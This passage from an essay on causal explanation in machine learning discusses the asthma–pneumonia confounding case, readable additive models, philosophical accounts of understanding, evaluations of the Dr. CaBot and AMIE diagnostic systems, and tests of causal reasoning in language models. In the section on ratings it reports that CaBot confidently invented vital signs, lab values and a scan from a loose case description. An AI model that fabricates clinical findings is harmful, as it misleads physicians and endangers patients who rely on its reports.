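If asthma is dangerous, moving the asthmatics to ordinary care would kill another 150 of them. If it is protective, the move would kill another 20, and asthmatics would still be at lower risk than other patients. The hospital's records are the same in both cases, so training produces the same weights and the same trace, and examining the network cannot reveal which case is real. In Pearl's notation, the network estimates P(death | asthma), but the hospital needs P(death | asthma, do(ordinary care)).

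McCormick (2026), in *Position*, makes a similar but more general argument about scientists using machine learning to look for mechanisms in observational data. When a model learns from a large number of indirect measurements, many incompatible mechanisms would produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data. Accurate predictions and coherent explanations are therefore both weak evidence that the model has found the right mechanism.

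More records from the same hospital would not help, because all the asthmatics in them would also have been treated in intensive care. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana gives a similar example from heart disease. If a hospital always gives certain heart patients a small daily dose of aspirin, its records include no such patients who went without it, so no model can learn from those records what would have happened without the aspirin.

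Real hospitals are less consistent, which helps a little. Suppose the doctors had left 100 of the asthmatics in ordinary care, and 14 of those died, against 36 of the 900 in intensive care. If the hospital had recorded who went where, an analyst could compare 14 per cent with 4 per cent and begin to suspect that asthma is dangerous. But the doctors had some reason for choosing those 100. The 14 per cent understates the risk the other 900 would have faced in ordinary care if the doctors kept back the mildest cases, and overstates it if they kept back patients too frail to benefit from intensive care. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising the care of patients like these is usually unethical.

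The sentence "asthma lowers the risk of death" may be true of the invented hospital, where asthma led doctors to order intensive care, and intensive care kept patients alive. By Woodward's test, giving someone asthma before she caught pneumonia might well have improved her chances there. The sentence is dangerous because it omits that the protection comes from the doctors' response to asthma. A hospital that acted on the sentence would have its doctors stop ordering intensive care for asthma patients, and the protection would disappear.

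Whether the network's figure is right therefore depends on how it is used. Caruana gives the example of an insurance company deciding how much money to set aside for patients who survive. The company needs the death rate under present treatment, so 5 per cent is correct for its purpose. A hospital that used the same figure to decide whom to admit could kill people. This supports the standard reading as far as predictions go, though the insurer still has no explanation of why asthmatics survive, even if it doesn't need one.

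### A model that doctors could read

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They used a generalised additive model, which has the form

g(E[*y*]) = β₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₚ(*x*ₚ)

Here E[*y*] is the probability of death, and g converts it into log odds, the same scale as *z* in the small networks above. β₀ is a baseline, and each *f* is a curve that gives the contribution of one input, such as age. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The researchers added terms of the form *f*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) for pairs of inputs that interact, which can be drawn as coloured maps. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs, so a reader could see the whole model in 56 graphs.

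A patient's risk score is the sum of a baseline and a number read off each graph. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of death of roughly 10 per cent. An age of 86 adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If every other graph contributed nothing, an 86-year-old with such a fever would score about −0.85, which corresponds to a 30 per cent risk.

The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana describes it as equal in accuracy to the best of the old networks on this dataset. It is a good test of the complexity reading because it is as accurate as those networks without being obscure. If that reading were correct, its 56 graphs should have come close to an expert's explanation of who dies of pneumonia and why.

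Like the rule learner, the additive model gave asthma a negative contribution to risk. Its graph for cancer showed a large positive contribution. Doctors can explain the cancer graph, since cancer and the drugs used to treat it leave patients open to infection. They can also see that the asthma graph is a bad guide to admissions, because they already know that asthma is dangerous. But nothing on the graphs shows that one reflects an effect of illness and the other an effect of treatment.

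Other graphs were harder to interpret. A history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care, but recommended investigating before editing the graphs. Predicted risk also jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the data.

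Interpreting the graph for heart rate required knowledge of how the hospital kept records rather than knowledge of medicine. The graph appeared to show no difference in risk between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which would be medically surprising. The researchers then found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Hospital staff had apparently considered these rates normal and entered them as zero, as they did for rates nobody had measured, so 91 per cent of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero.

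Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting readable graphs causally. The graphs accurately explain the model's predictions, but they are based on correlation. If an analyst adds or removes an input and retrains the model, the graphs for the remaining inputs change. For example, removing blood pressure could change the graph for cancer, even though cancer's effect on the body would stay the same.

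An expert can correct the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. To redraw it, she must decide how much to raise the risk, and she can't work that out from the records. In the invented example, the right figure is 20 per cent if asthma is dangerous and 7 per cent if it is protective. She has to get the number from another source, much as MYCIN's builders had to do for their causal facts.

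Leaving asthma out of the training data is a worse solution. The 2015 paper lists it among the possible repairs for a network, but by 2017 Caruana had concluded that removing such variables does not solve the problem. A model could probably still learn part of the same pattern from other inputs, such as wheezing, where nobody would think to look for it. Caruana recommends keeping the variable during training, so that the pattern appears in its own graph, and then editing that graph.

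Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model ever trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are statistically true but wrong for the model's purpose. He gives no count to support this, and he has spent years promoting readable models, so this is an experienced researcher's impression rather than a finding. But the pneumonia data alone produced at least three suspected examples.

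### Evidence from outside the model

One could object that this asks too much of a model, because scientists rarely expect a model to explain anything without other evidence. A network might contribute to a causal explanation once researchers connect it to the right facts.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan defends a view of this kind in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She argues that the main obstacle to using a network to understand the world is link uncertainty, rather than the network's obscurity. Link uncertainty is her term for a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to be about.

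Her simplest example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregated cities, which he ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30 per cent of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though a coin will stay where it is with only 30 per cent similar neighbours. The model showed how segregation could arise from individual preferences alone. It began to explain actual cities only years later, when researchers found some evidence that people's preferences do affect where they move. The details of its programming made no difference.

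Sullivan then compares three neural networks whose workings are about equally hard to understand. One identifies skin cancer from photographs of moles. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so she thinks the network can add to their understanding. Another guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites, and its builders offered it as support for a theory about hormones in the womb. Many of the features it used came from grooming and posing, which have nothing to do with hormones, so it does not support the theory.

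The third network, Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records and falls between the other two. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting uncomplicated diabetes. Its builders suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is a poor indicator of who is ill. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests, which is close to what happened with asthma.

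The pneumonia study supports half of Sullivan's argument. The additive model was fully readable but had the same fault as the rule learner, so making the model readable did not produce an explanation. But the study also shows why obscurity matters. Doctors had long known that age, fever and other illnesses affect who dies of pneumonia, so there was plenty of evidence connecting the inputs to the outcome before anyone saw the asthma rule. The doubtful link was the specific one between asthma and lower risk, and the researchers learned of it by reading a model. Sullivan requires modellers to know roughly which features a network relies on, so that they can catch a network that tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. With pneumonia, a check thorough enough to catch the asthma pattern would amount to reading most of the model.

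Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that Sullivan has misidentified the obstacle. In Jensen's view, networks capture real dependencies in the world, but people remain uncertain about the causal mechanisms behind them. Jensen calls this mechanism uncertainty. The term fits the asthma case better than Sullivan's, because the doctors accepted that asthmatics died less often and questioned only the reason.

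Stefan Buijsman, also a philosopher, makes a stronger claim for machine learning. He argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that neural networks can produce causal explanations if people build them for that purpose. Researchers first need a causal graph, a diagram with arrows that show which variables affect which. They then estimate how strong each effect is.

Networks can help with the first stage, though not reliably. In one method that Buijsman describes, researchers train a network for each candidate graph, then use another network to pick the one that generates the most realistic data. In 100 runs, this method found one true arrow 54 times and drew it backwards 35 times. Other methods leave some arrows without a direction, so a person has to supply it.

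For the second stage, Buijsman recommends a technique called double machine learning, which uses two equations:

*y* = θ*T* + g(*X*) + E₁
*T* = m(*X*) + E₂

In the invented hospital, *y* would be death, *T* would be intensive care, and *X* would be asthma and anything else on record. θ is the effect of intensive care, and the E terms are the unexplained variation. One network learns to predict who goes to intensive care, and another who dies. The analyst subtracts each prediction from what happened and compares the differences.

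In the version of the example where 900 of the 1,000 asthmatics went to intensive care, an asthmatic's predicted chance of intensive care is 0.9 and predicted chance of death is 0.05. Patients who went to intensive care have a treatment value of 1, which is 0.1 above the prediction, and their death rate of 0.04 was 0.01 below the prediction. Patients who stayed on the ward have a treatment value of 0, which is 0.9 below the prediction, and their death rate of 0.14 was 0.09 above the prediction. For both groups, dividing the difference in death rate by the difference in treatment gives θ = −0.1, so intensive care cuts an asthmatic's risk of death by 10 percentage points.

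This is an answer to the hospital's question, and an ordinary predictive network would not have given it. It depends on two conditions, however. If all 1,000 asthmatics had gone to intensive care, nothing would have been left over to compare. The answer is also wrong if the doctors chose patients by some sign of severity that nobody wrote down. Buijsman accepts that a person has to supply assumptions of this sort, and notes that the same is true of every other method of causal inference. (He calls the level of care a confounder of asthma's effect on death. Strictly, it is a step on the way from asthma to survival, which is why the calculation here treats care as the cause under study.)

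Buijsman is less hopeful about networks trained only to predict. Researchers have begun to extract small causal models from large networks and to check them by intervening on both the model and the network. One team did this with Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, as it judged whether a price fell within a given range. Causal models with at most two intermediate steps matched Alpaca's behaviour in 85 per cent of test cases. This is the kind of evidence the complexity reading requires. But Buijsman points out that a causal model extracted in the same way from a pneumonia network would still have asthma lowering the risk of death, so it would explain the network's output but be wrong about the patients. He regards such models as candidate explanations that scientists would have to test by intervening in the world.

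Ezequiel López-Rubio and Emanuele Ratti doubt that even this much is likely in molecular biology. Their *Data Science and Molecular Biology* adopts the mechanists' standard of explanation and adds that a scientist must be able to use the description of a mechanism, for example to decide which molecule to block and to predict what will follow. A learning program generally predicts better with more variables, but a person given too many can no longer work out what affects what. A model that predicts osteoporosis, a weakening of the bones, from age alone is easy to understand but crude. A better one also needs sex, weight, family history, smoking, medication and other factors, all of which interact. *Mechanistic Models and the Explanatory Limits of Machine Learning* (Ratti and López-Rubio 2018) concludes that a mechanistic model explains less as it gains components.

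The pneumonia study fits this trade-off poorly. The additive model was as accurate as the networks and people could still read it, yet it did not reveal a mechanism. With 46 recorded facts per patient, the problem was small by the standards of genetics, so its size was not the obstacle. The trade-off may well be steeper in genetics. The study also supports a simpler point from López-Rubio and Ratti, that a learning program can establish that an input and an output go together, but people then have to find out what connects them, by experiment or from what they already know.

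For explanations of the world, the asthma case favours the view that neural networks' explanations differ from an expert's in kind rather than in complexity, but it does not show that this gap is specific to neural networks. The rule learner, the logistic regression and the additive model had the same gap, and so would a physician who had only the records. The project's doctors could fill it because they knew how dangerous asthma is in pneumonia and how hospitals respond to it.

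## An AI diagnostician compared with expert physicians

The pneumonia networks learned only from patients' records, so they lacked the doctors' knowledge of asthma and intensive care. Language models learn from textbooks and journals, which contain much of that knowledge, and can write it out in sentences. Researchers can therefore ask physicians to judge a model's explanation of an illness against another physician's.

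Many of these comparisons use a teaching exercise called the clinicopathological conference. A patient's doctors present the history, symptoms and first test results to their colleagues. An invited expert who took no part in the patient's care then reasons aloud towards a diagnosis, explaining why each possible disease fits or doesn't. Finally, the doctors reveal what the illness was. Richard Cabot of Massachusetts General Hospital made the exercise part of medical training at Harvard in 1900, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* has printed the cases since 1923. Arjun Manrai, a Harvard researcher quoted in Caruso's *An AI System With Detailed Diagnostic Reasoning Makes Its Case*, calls the cases "filled with distractions and red herrings".

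### How Dr. CaBot works

Manrai and Thomas Buckley, a doctoral student, built a system called Dr. CaBot to take the invited expert's place. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The system is built around o3, an OpenAI language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers.

CaBot first finds the two past conferences most similar to the new case, out of more than 6,000. It compares their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model has computed from the case presentations so that similar texts have similar lists. CaBot gives o3 only the sections in which the experts argued for their diagnoses, with instructions to reproduce their style. o3 then runs up to 25 searches of 1.6 million abstracts from leading medical journals, each returning five articles, and writes a discussion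 with citations. The researchers removed the published case from the search results so that CaBot could not look up the answer. For the spoken version, o3 turns the discussion into slides and a script, and a speech program reads the script aloud.

The team put much of its effort into making CaBot sound like an expert. CaBot's instructions discourage bullet points and closing summaries, which the printed discussions lack, and call for "uh" and "um" in the narration. The researchers also used nine practice cases to revise the system in response to physicians' comments.

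### The toothpick case

On 8 October 2025 the journal printed a discussion by CaBot beside one by Gurpreet Dhaliwal, a physician in San Francisco known for his diagnostic skill. CaBot's was the first AI-generated diagnosis the journal had published. According to NEJM Clinician, both received the same case presentation and initial imaging, and neither had access to the other's reasoning.

The patient was a 36-year-old construction worker who drank heavily. He had pain in his abdomen and back, followed by fever, vomiting and trouble breathing. Tests found the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* in his blood, signs of infection in his lungs, and a clot in the vein from his right kidney. Scans also showed a bridge of soft tissue between that kidney and the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine.

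Dhaliwal could not find one disease that convincingly explained all this. Mole (2025), in *Man gets drunk, wakes up with a medical mystery*, recounts how he worked out a sequence of events instead:

heavy drinking → weakened cough and gag reflexes → food inhaled and an object swallowed → a hole in the duodenum → infection → bacteria in the blood

The bacterium can cause infections after an injury to the gut, which drew Dhaliwal's attention to the tissue beside the duodenum. The pattern in the lungs suggested pneumonia from inhaled food, a known risk of heavy drinking. He reasoned that a man who had inhaled food might also have swallowed something that wasn't food. Coins, batteries and small bones tend to show up on scans, and none did, so he considered objects made of plant material and settled on a wooden toothpick. He recommended an endoscopy, which uses a camera to look inside the body.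 On the man's third day in hospital, doctors found a toothpick that had gone through the duodenum into the right kidney.

Dhaliwal's account is a causal explanation in a strong sense. It gives a mechanism for each step and gives reasons against the alternatives, and the endoscopy could have proved it wrong.

Caruso reports that CaBot reasoned through the case differently but reached a "comparable final diagnosis", in the view of Manrai and Buckley, who built the system. The journal offered no independent verdict. Its editors warned in a note that CaBot's discussion "has not been analyzed for correctness" and said they had kept any factual errors so that readers could see the system's strengths and limitations.

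### Two routes to the same diagnosis

Three months earlier, Daniel Restrepo, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, had competed against CaBot before an audience at Harvard. *If AI can diagnose patients, what are doctors for?* (Khullar, 2025) describes both presentations. The patient was a 41-year-old man with ten days of fever, swollen ankles and a painful rash on his shins. A scan had found small nodules in his lungs and enlarged lymph nodes in his chest.

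Restrepo picked out four symptoms that he thought belonged together and considered lymphoma, infection and autoimmune disease. The illness had come on too fast for lymphoma. An unusual infection was unlikely in a man with normal immunity and no known risky travel, and it would not have explained his painful joints. Restrepo concluded that the man had Löfgren syndrome, a rare form of the inflammatory disease sarcoidosis. The man had improved on steroids, which supported the diagnosis.

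CaBot, which had six minutes to prepare compared with Restrepo's six weeks, reached the same diagnosis but relied more on the scan. It noted that the nodules followed the lymphatic vessels and that the lungs had none of the cavities that might have suggested tuberculosis. Adam Rodman, a physician who works with Manrai, told the audience that very few people would have built their reasoning on those details. CaBot also recommended a lymph-node biopsy, which most experts consider unnecessary, though the man's own doctors had thought about doing one.

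Both presentations gave good contrastive explanations of why the diagnosis should be sarcoidosis rather than tuberculosis or lymphoma. But neither explained what had caused the man's disease, and the cause of sarcoidosis is unknown. Success in these conferences can therefore show skill at identifying diseases without showing the causal reasoning that Dhaliwal used to get from beer to a toothpick.

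### The blinded comparison

Buckley and colleagues also ran a larger test. Five internal medicine physicians, two fully qualified specialists and three in training, read pairs of written discussions without knowing who had written them. In each pair, one discussion came from CaBot and the other from the journal's original expert.

The researchers started with conferences published between 2023 and February 2025 and left out the nine they had used to develop CaBot. They excluded cases that were mainly about treatment, and cases where the expert already knew the diagnosis, had helped care for the patient, had presented figures or tables, or had used information missing from the printed case presentation. They took the 29 most recent of the remaining cases to reduce the risk that o3 had memorised them. The physicians returned answers on 27 cases, and four of those had two assessors each, which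 made 31 pairs of texts.

The physicians correctly identified the source in 16 of the 62 trials (26 per cent), with one "unsure" response counted as wrong. One physician praised CaBot's text for its "human speech patterns" and thought the human expert's had "AI speech patterns".

The physicians probably did notice a difference between CaBot's text and the expert's but thought CaBot's read more like an expert's, although Buckley and colleagues conclude that they could not distinguish the two. If the physicians had been guessing, they should have been right about half the time. The 62 trials weren't independent, because a physician who mistakes CaBot's text for the expert's will probably get both texts in the pair wrong. But even if every pair was either wholly right or wholly wrong, the physicians got 8 of 31 pairs right, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 14 to 43 per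 cent, which is still below half.

For 22 of the cases, the physicians also rated both texts from 1 to 5 on overall quality, justification of each diagnosis, citations, and how well the text would engage a learner. They rated CaBot higher on all four. This is good evidence that CaBot can write a persuasive discussion, but it comes from only five physicians in one specialty. The exclusions made the comparison fairer by giving both sides the same information, but they also removed cases in which an expert had contributed something extra.

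### Patients without a diagnosis

The conferences present polished cases with known answers. For a harder test, Buckley and colleagues used doctors' referral letters to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for people whose illnesses remain unexplained after extensive testing. They ran CaBot on GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, and a genetic counsellor compared CaBot's answers with the network's conclusions.

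| Referral letters | Correct broad category | Specific diagnosis or gene named |
|---|---|---|
| All 72 | 50 (69%) | 46 (64%) |
| 26 patients the network evaluated and diagnosed | 16 (62%) | 13 (50%) |
| 46 patients with only a suggested diagnosis | 34 (74%) | 33 (72%) |
| 26 patients whose letters did not mention the diagnosis | 10 (38%) | 8 (31%) |

The bottom row, which overlaps with the two above it, is the most informative. By subtraction, CaBot named the specific diagnosis for 38 of the other 46 patients (83 per cent), whose letters had apparently already mentioned it. For them, CaBot may have done little more than pick out a suspicion that a doctor had written down. The headline figure of 69 per cent is also generous because it counts broad categories, and for most patients it measures agreement with a hypothesis that nobody had confirmed. Still, naming the disease for 8 of 26 patients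 from letters that did not mention it is a considerable achievement.

### AMIE and other comparisons

CaBot receives a case that physicians have already written up, whereas AMIE, a Google system, questions patients itself. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested an earlier version of AMIE on 302 published cases. Its top ten suggestions included the correct diagnosis in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for clinicians working without help.

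*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) then tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. One hundred adults typed answers to its questions up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation and never had to stop one. The study excluded emergencies, mental health complaints and known pregnancies, so these were not the clinic's most dangerous cases.

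Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 90 per cent of cases and among its top three in 75 per cent. Evaluators rated the lists and treatment plans of AMIE and the clinic's practitioners without knowing the source of each. They found no significant difference in the quality of the lists or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but rated the practitioners' plans as more practical and better value for money. The practitioners had received AMIE's conversation and list before the appointment, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE's.

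Brodeur also led a study that *Science* published in April 2026. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports that OpenAI's o1-preview model made an exact or very close diagnosis for 67 per cent of 76 emergency patients, compared with 55 and 50 per cent for two doctors. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) notes that the model used only text, while doctors also have to attend to images, sounds and a patient's manner. Rodman is an author of the CaBot, AMIE clinic and emergency studies, so the three studies do not come from unconnected groups. According to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), Microsoft reports that its system is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

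Most of these figures show that the systems often diagnose patients correctly, but they don't measure the quality of the explanations. A physician also has to decide what to do about the diagnosis, and CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, by a medical educator, argues that this usually means choosing among several reasonable options. The clinic's practitioners did better than AMIE on this kind of judgement.

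### What the ratings measure

A high rating for a discussion could mean that it is plausible, that it is correct about the patient, or that it faithfully describes how the system reached its diagnosis. The blinded study mostly measures plausibility. The physicians who rated the discussions could notice a bad argument or an unsuitable citation, but their approval doesn't establish that each causal claim is true.

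Khullar gave CaBot a loose description of a man whose bowel had twisted after a long bike ride and a large dinner. CaBot produced a confident presentation full of invented vital signs, laboratory values and examination findings, including the sound of liquid sloshing in the stomach. It also described a scan Khullar had not mentioned, and wrongly concluded that the man's stomach had twisted. Anyone who saw only the presentation could have found it convincing. When Khullar supplied a formal summary by the man's doctors, CaBot apparently invented nothing and came close to the right answer. Its explanations may therefore be most reliable when physicians have already gathered and organised the facts, as they have for every published conference.

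Buckley and colleagues also built a test that comes closer to grading the reasoning. CPC-Bench contains 47,648 questions in ten tasks, drawn from 7,102 conferences. In one task, a model must list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, and another model compares the list with the original expert's. If the expert gave ten pieces of evidence and the model gives eight, six of which match, it scores 6/10 for recall and 6/8 for precision. These scores measure agreement with the expert, so CaBot would lose precision for citing the pattern of lung nodules if the expert had not mentioned it, even if the observation was sound.

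CaBot answered 81 per cent of the benchmark's text questions correctly, compared with 76 per cent for o3 alone. The literature search helped most with finding sources. CaBot listed the right citation among its first ten suggestions in 54 per cent of cases, while o3 alone did so in 27 per cent. Better citations make an explanation easier to check, but they don't show that the cited article influenced the diagnosis.

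Neither the ratings nor the benchmark scores measure faithfulness. The spoken version can't be a live report of CaBot's reasoning, because o3 writes the script after the discussion is finished. In the Harvard contest, CaBot's narrator described a cat scratch as something "I keep in the back of my mind", but that line came from a script written to sound like an expert. Restrepo also prepared his slides after working out the answer, so they don't prove how he reached it either.

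In one CPC-Bench task, the researchers removed normal findings from the cases, such as a statement that the lymph nodes were not enlarged. Experts often use such findings to rule diseases out, yet the models' accuracy for their first choice fell by only about 2 to 3 per cent on average. A model can therefore often name the right disease without findings that an expert might cite against the alternatives. This doesn't show that any particular explanation was unfaithful, because other evidence may have been enough in most cases.

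### Whether the system can commit to an explanation and use it

A critic could accept all these results and still say that CaBot only recites explanations, whereas Dhaliwal believed that the man had swallowed a toothpick and used that belief to decide where to look. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart gives a careful account of why belief and use matter. However, his subject is whether people understand an event because a neural network has predicted it, not whether the network itself understands.

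Beisbart draws five conditions from the philosophical literature. A person who understands why something happened must have an explanation, the explanation must be at least largely correct, and she must accept it, be justified in accepting it, and be able to draw inferences from it. For the last condition, he uses the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities, which includes putting the explanation in one's own words, working out what would follow if the cause were slightly different, and finding the right explanation when the event is slightly different.

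His main example is a network that predicts the weather. Its calculation can be written as an argument: the air has these temperatures and pressures now, the weather depends on them as the network's function specifies, and therefore a storm will come. The second premise may contain a hidden law of nature or rest only on correlations, and scientists who have only trained and run the network don't know which. They therefore have no stated explanation to accept or use. A scientist can believe that the network contains the right explanation and still be unable to use it, much as someone can trust that Berta knows where the party is and still be unable to get there without the address.

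Beisbart concedes that networks may well contain explanations, and that researchers can sometimes find causes by running a network on many different inputs, provided they already know enough to rule out misleading associations. A scientist might also use the network to work out what would happen if circumstances were different, though Beisbart thinks the understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together. He accepts that success across an extremely broad range of cases could be a reason to think that a network tracks real causes, but he considers this argument inappropriate for present networks because their range is usually narrow.

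CaBot avoids the first of these difficulties because it states its explanation in words. A physician who reads the explanation can check the citations, order the recommended test and reason about what would change the diagnosis. If the explanation is correct and she has good grounds for accepting it, she can meet all five conditions, even if she knows nothing about o3's weights. Language models also cover far more subjects than a weather network, though this might be partly because they recall explanations from their training text.

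Physicians don't always make good use of a model's help. In a study by McDuff and colleagues, clinicians included the correct diagnosis in their top ten in 44 per cent of cases when they used search engines and standard references, and in 52 per cent when they had AMIE's help, but AMIE alone reached 59 per cent.

It is harder to say whether the system itself accepts its explanation. Acceptance should at least mean keeping to an explanation until there is a reason to change it, even without a feeling of conviction. Khullar describes a study in which Rodman's team gave a chatbot doctors' working diagnoses and told it to ignore them when forming a second opinion, but it frequently anchored its analysis to them anyway. There is little reason to say that a system accepts its explanations if they shift towards whatever its user already thinks. It is CaBot's builders who stand behind its answers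 in public, and Manrai told Caruso that there was "great potential to be embarrassed".

There is better evidence that such systems can use a diagnosis. A physician can ask CaBot follow-up questions about a case, such as why it rejected a disease or what result would change its conclusion, though it answers without searching the literature again. Buckley and colleagues did not report how good these answers are, but they found that o3's diagnostic accuracy rose by 28 percentage points between the first and fifth stages of a case, so the model uses new evidence as it arrives.

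AMIE goes further because it has to decide what to ask. Brodeur and colleagues designed it to keep a working list of diagnoses and a record of missing information, and to choose questions that help distinguish between the diagnoses. Before giving its assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and asks the patient to correct any mistakes. AMIE's high accuracy suggests that this approach works, although the trial did not test whether the listed diagnoses determined the questions.

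A more direct test of whether CaBot can use its explanation would change one fact in a case and keep the rest the same. An examiner could present the toothpick case again but say that the man never drank, or that a scan had shown a coin in his duodenum. Dhaliwal could say which parts of his explanation still held and which had to change. If CaBot can use its explanation in Hills's sense, it should change the same parts, even when no published case contains that combination of facts.

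## Language models tested on causal questions

Changing one fact in a case and keeping the rest, as an examiner could with the toothpick patient, helps show whether a model works out causes or repeats what it has read. Researchers have run such tests since 2023, but on much simpler material than a hospital case. A typical question has a handful of variables, a few causal links between them, and a yes-or-no answer.

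The tests grew out of a dispute over whether language models answer causal questions from the facts of a case or by producing words that usually go together in their training text. A model that correctly names ibuprofen as the cause of an ulcer may have done either, so one correct answer isn't enough to tell which.

### The causal parrots argument

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models recite causal facts and do not infer them. The argument starts from a theorem about Pearl's three levels, which says that observations of a system can't settle what an intervention would do unless someone adds causal assumptions. The asthma records had this same difficulty. A language model learns only from observations, since it never changes anything in the world during training to see what follows. Models answer many causal questions correctly, even though this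 argument implies that they should fail, however large they are.

One proposed explanation is that the training text contains the missing assumptions. A physicist could infer that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, but Wikipedia already states it. This statement appears alongside questions about the same subject in the training text, so a program that learns only which words occur together will learn to give the right answer.

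Zečević and colleagues use structural causal models, which are sets of equations that calculate each variable from its causes, to describe how training text can contain causal facts. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because wealth increases both. Figures for chocolate and laureates alone can't show that, but a sentence in a book could state that wealth affects both and that neither affects the other. Anyone who had read that sentence could say that handing out chocolate won't produce laureates. Zečević and colleagues call a model whose variables are facts about another causal model a "meta" model, and they think training text comes from something of this kind.

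They then conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error. If so, nobody should expect correct answers about causal relations that no one has written down.

This last step is weak. Zečević and colleagues say that proving it would require identifying the process that put the causal facts into the text and showing that reciting them is the best answer under the training objective. They consider both nearly infeasible. The theorem doesn't fully support their conclusion either. It rules out causal answers from data without causal assumptions, but an examiner can put the assumptions in the question. A model that had learned the rules of causal inference from textbooks could then apply them to a case nobody had described before.

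Their own experiments, on models that are now long out of date, gave mixed results. They asked 20 questions about chains such as "A causes B, B causes C. Does A cause C?" GPT-3 answered 9 correctly, and all 20 after the researchers showed it worked examples. They object, reasonably, that the examples give the model the procedure, much as a child can follow the steps of a sum without understanding them. GPT-4 answered all 20 without examples, but an earlier version of the questions was already online and may have been in its training text. In another test, which used invented concepts such as "Quab" and "Blaong", GPT-3 got none of six questions right and GPT-4 got all six.

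### The case for the models

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues took a more favourable view the same year, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They tested language models on the Tübingen pairs, 108 pairs of variables in which the task is to say which variable affects the other. They gave the models only the variables' names, whereas statistical methods use measurements. Zečević and colleagues concede that the models' accuracy was impressive at first glance.

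There is a good case for taking such results seriously even if the knowledge comes from reading. The doctors on the pneumonia project supplied knowledge that was not in the records, and the analysis was useless without it. A model that can suggest the direction of the arrows in a causal graph could help an analyst in the same way.

Zečević and colleagues reply that the success fits their theory, and that Kıcıman and colleagues accepted recitation as a reasonable explanation. They also point out that the collection's makers don't guarantee its answers. As an example of why a high score means little, they cite a pair made up of the protein content of a cow's milk and the week in which somebody tested it. This example may work against them, because someone who had never read about milk could still answer it by reasoning that nothing about a cow can change what week it is. A model could make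 the same small inference from a general principle.

In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Bauer and colleagues argued that models could already use existing causal knowledge to answer questions, like several domain experts combined. They thought models could not yet discover new causal knowledge or answer precisely enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Questions that nobody can answer from memory

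Researchers have three main ways to keep a model from answering causal questions from memory. They can ask about events that happened after the model's training ended, which is why those who tested Dr. CaBot chose the most recent cases. The model is then unlikely to have memorised the answer, but a new case may closely resemble an old one. Researchers can also replace the variables' names with invented words, so that nothing the model has read about ulcers or altitude will help. Finally, they can state the causal graph in the question, so that the model only has to reason from it.

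The second and third methods work well together. Suppose that, in a question, zelk affects both morv and prum, and morv also affects prum. Half the cases have zelk. Morv occurs in 80 per cent of the cases with zelk and 20 per cent of those without. The chance of prum is as follows:

| Zelk | Morv | Chance of prum |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60% |
| Yes | No | 70% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
| No | No | 20% |

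Does morv make prum more likely?

A simple comparison suggests that it does. Of the cases with morv, 80 per cent have zelk, so the chance of prum among them is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 per cent. Of the cases without morv, only 20 per cent have zelk, and the chance of prum is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 20 = 30 per cent. But zelk affects both morv and prum, so it confounds the comparison. Someone who gave morv to every case would not change how many have zelk, which would stay at half:

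P(prum | do(morv)) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35
P(prum | do(no morv)) = 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45

The correct answer is no, because morv lowers the chance of prum by 10 percentage points.

If one arrow is reversed, so that morv affects zelk, and the numbers stay the same, zelk becomes a step on the way from morv to prum instead of a confounder. Giving morv to every case would also make zelk more common, so the simple comparison of 50 with 30 per cent is the right one, and the answer is yes. A rule that uses only the numbers therefore cannot get both versions right.

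### CLadder and its shortcuts

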